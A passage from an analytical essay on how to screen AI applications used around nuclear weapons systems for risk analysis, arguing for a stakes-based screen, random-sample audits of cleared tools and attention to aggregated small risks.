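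However, Cox, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, says the common assumption that the rough ratings in risk matrices can reliably screen out lesser problems "is not necessarily justified". A count of Lin's criteria would fail in the same way. The biometric vault door meets five criteria and would probably pass the screen, while the film recommender meets three and might go to the analysts.

A better screen would use the stakes alone. Any application whose error could contribute to a launch, a detonation or the loss of a weapon would go to the analysts, however many other criteria it met. The analysts would then use the other criteria to decide where to look. If a tool isn't separable, they should study what happens when it stops working. If it has no ground truth, they should put a wide range around its error rate.

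Reviewers could check the screen by fully analysing a random sample of the applications it had cleared. If they examined 60 and found none that should have gone to the analysts, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1 in 20 of the cleared applications were mistakes. The sample should include clerical tools, since the false report about the Chinese ship began with a question to a chatbot.

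Small risks can also add up. If the screen cleared 200 applications, and each had a 1 in 1,000,000,000 chance per year of contributing to a mistaken launch, their combined risk would be twice Saltini and Pan's limit. Nobody could measure such small risks individually. The screen should therefore clear an application only if engineers can show that its output has no path to the warning system, the weapons or the people who control them.
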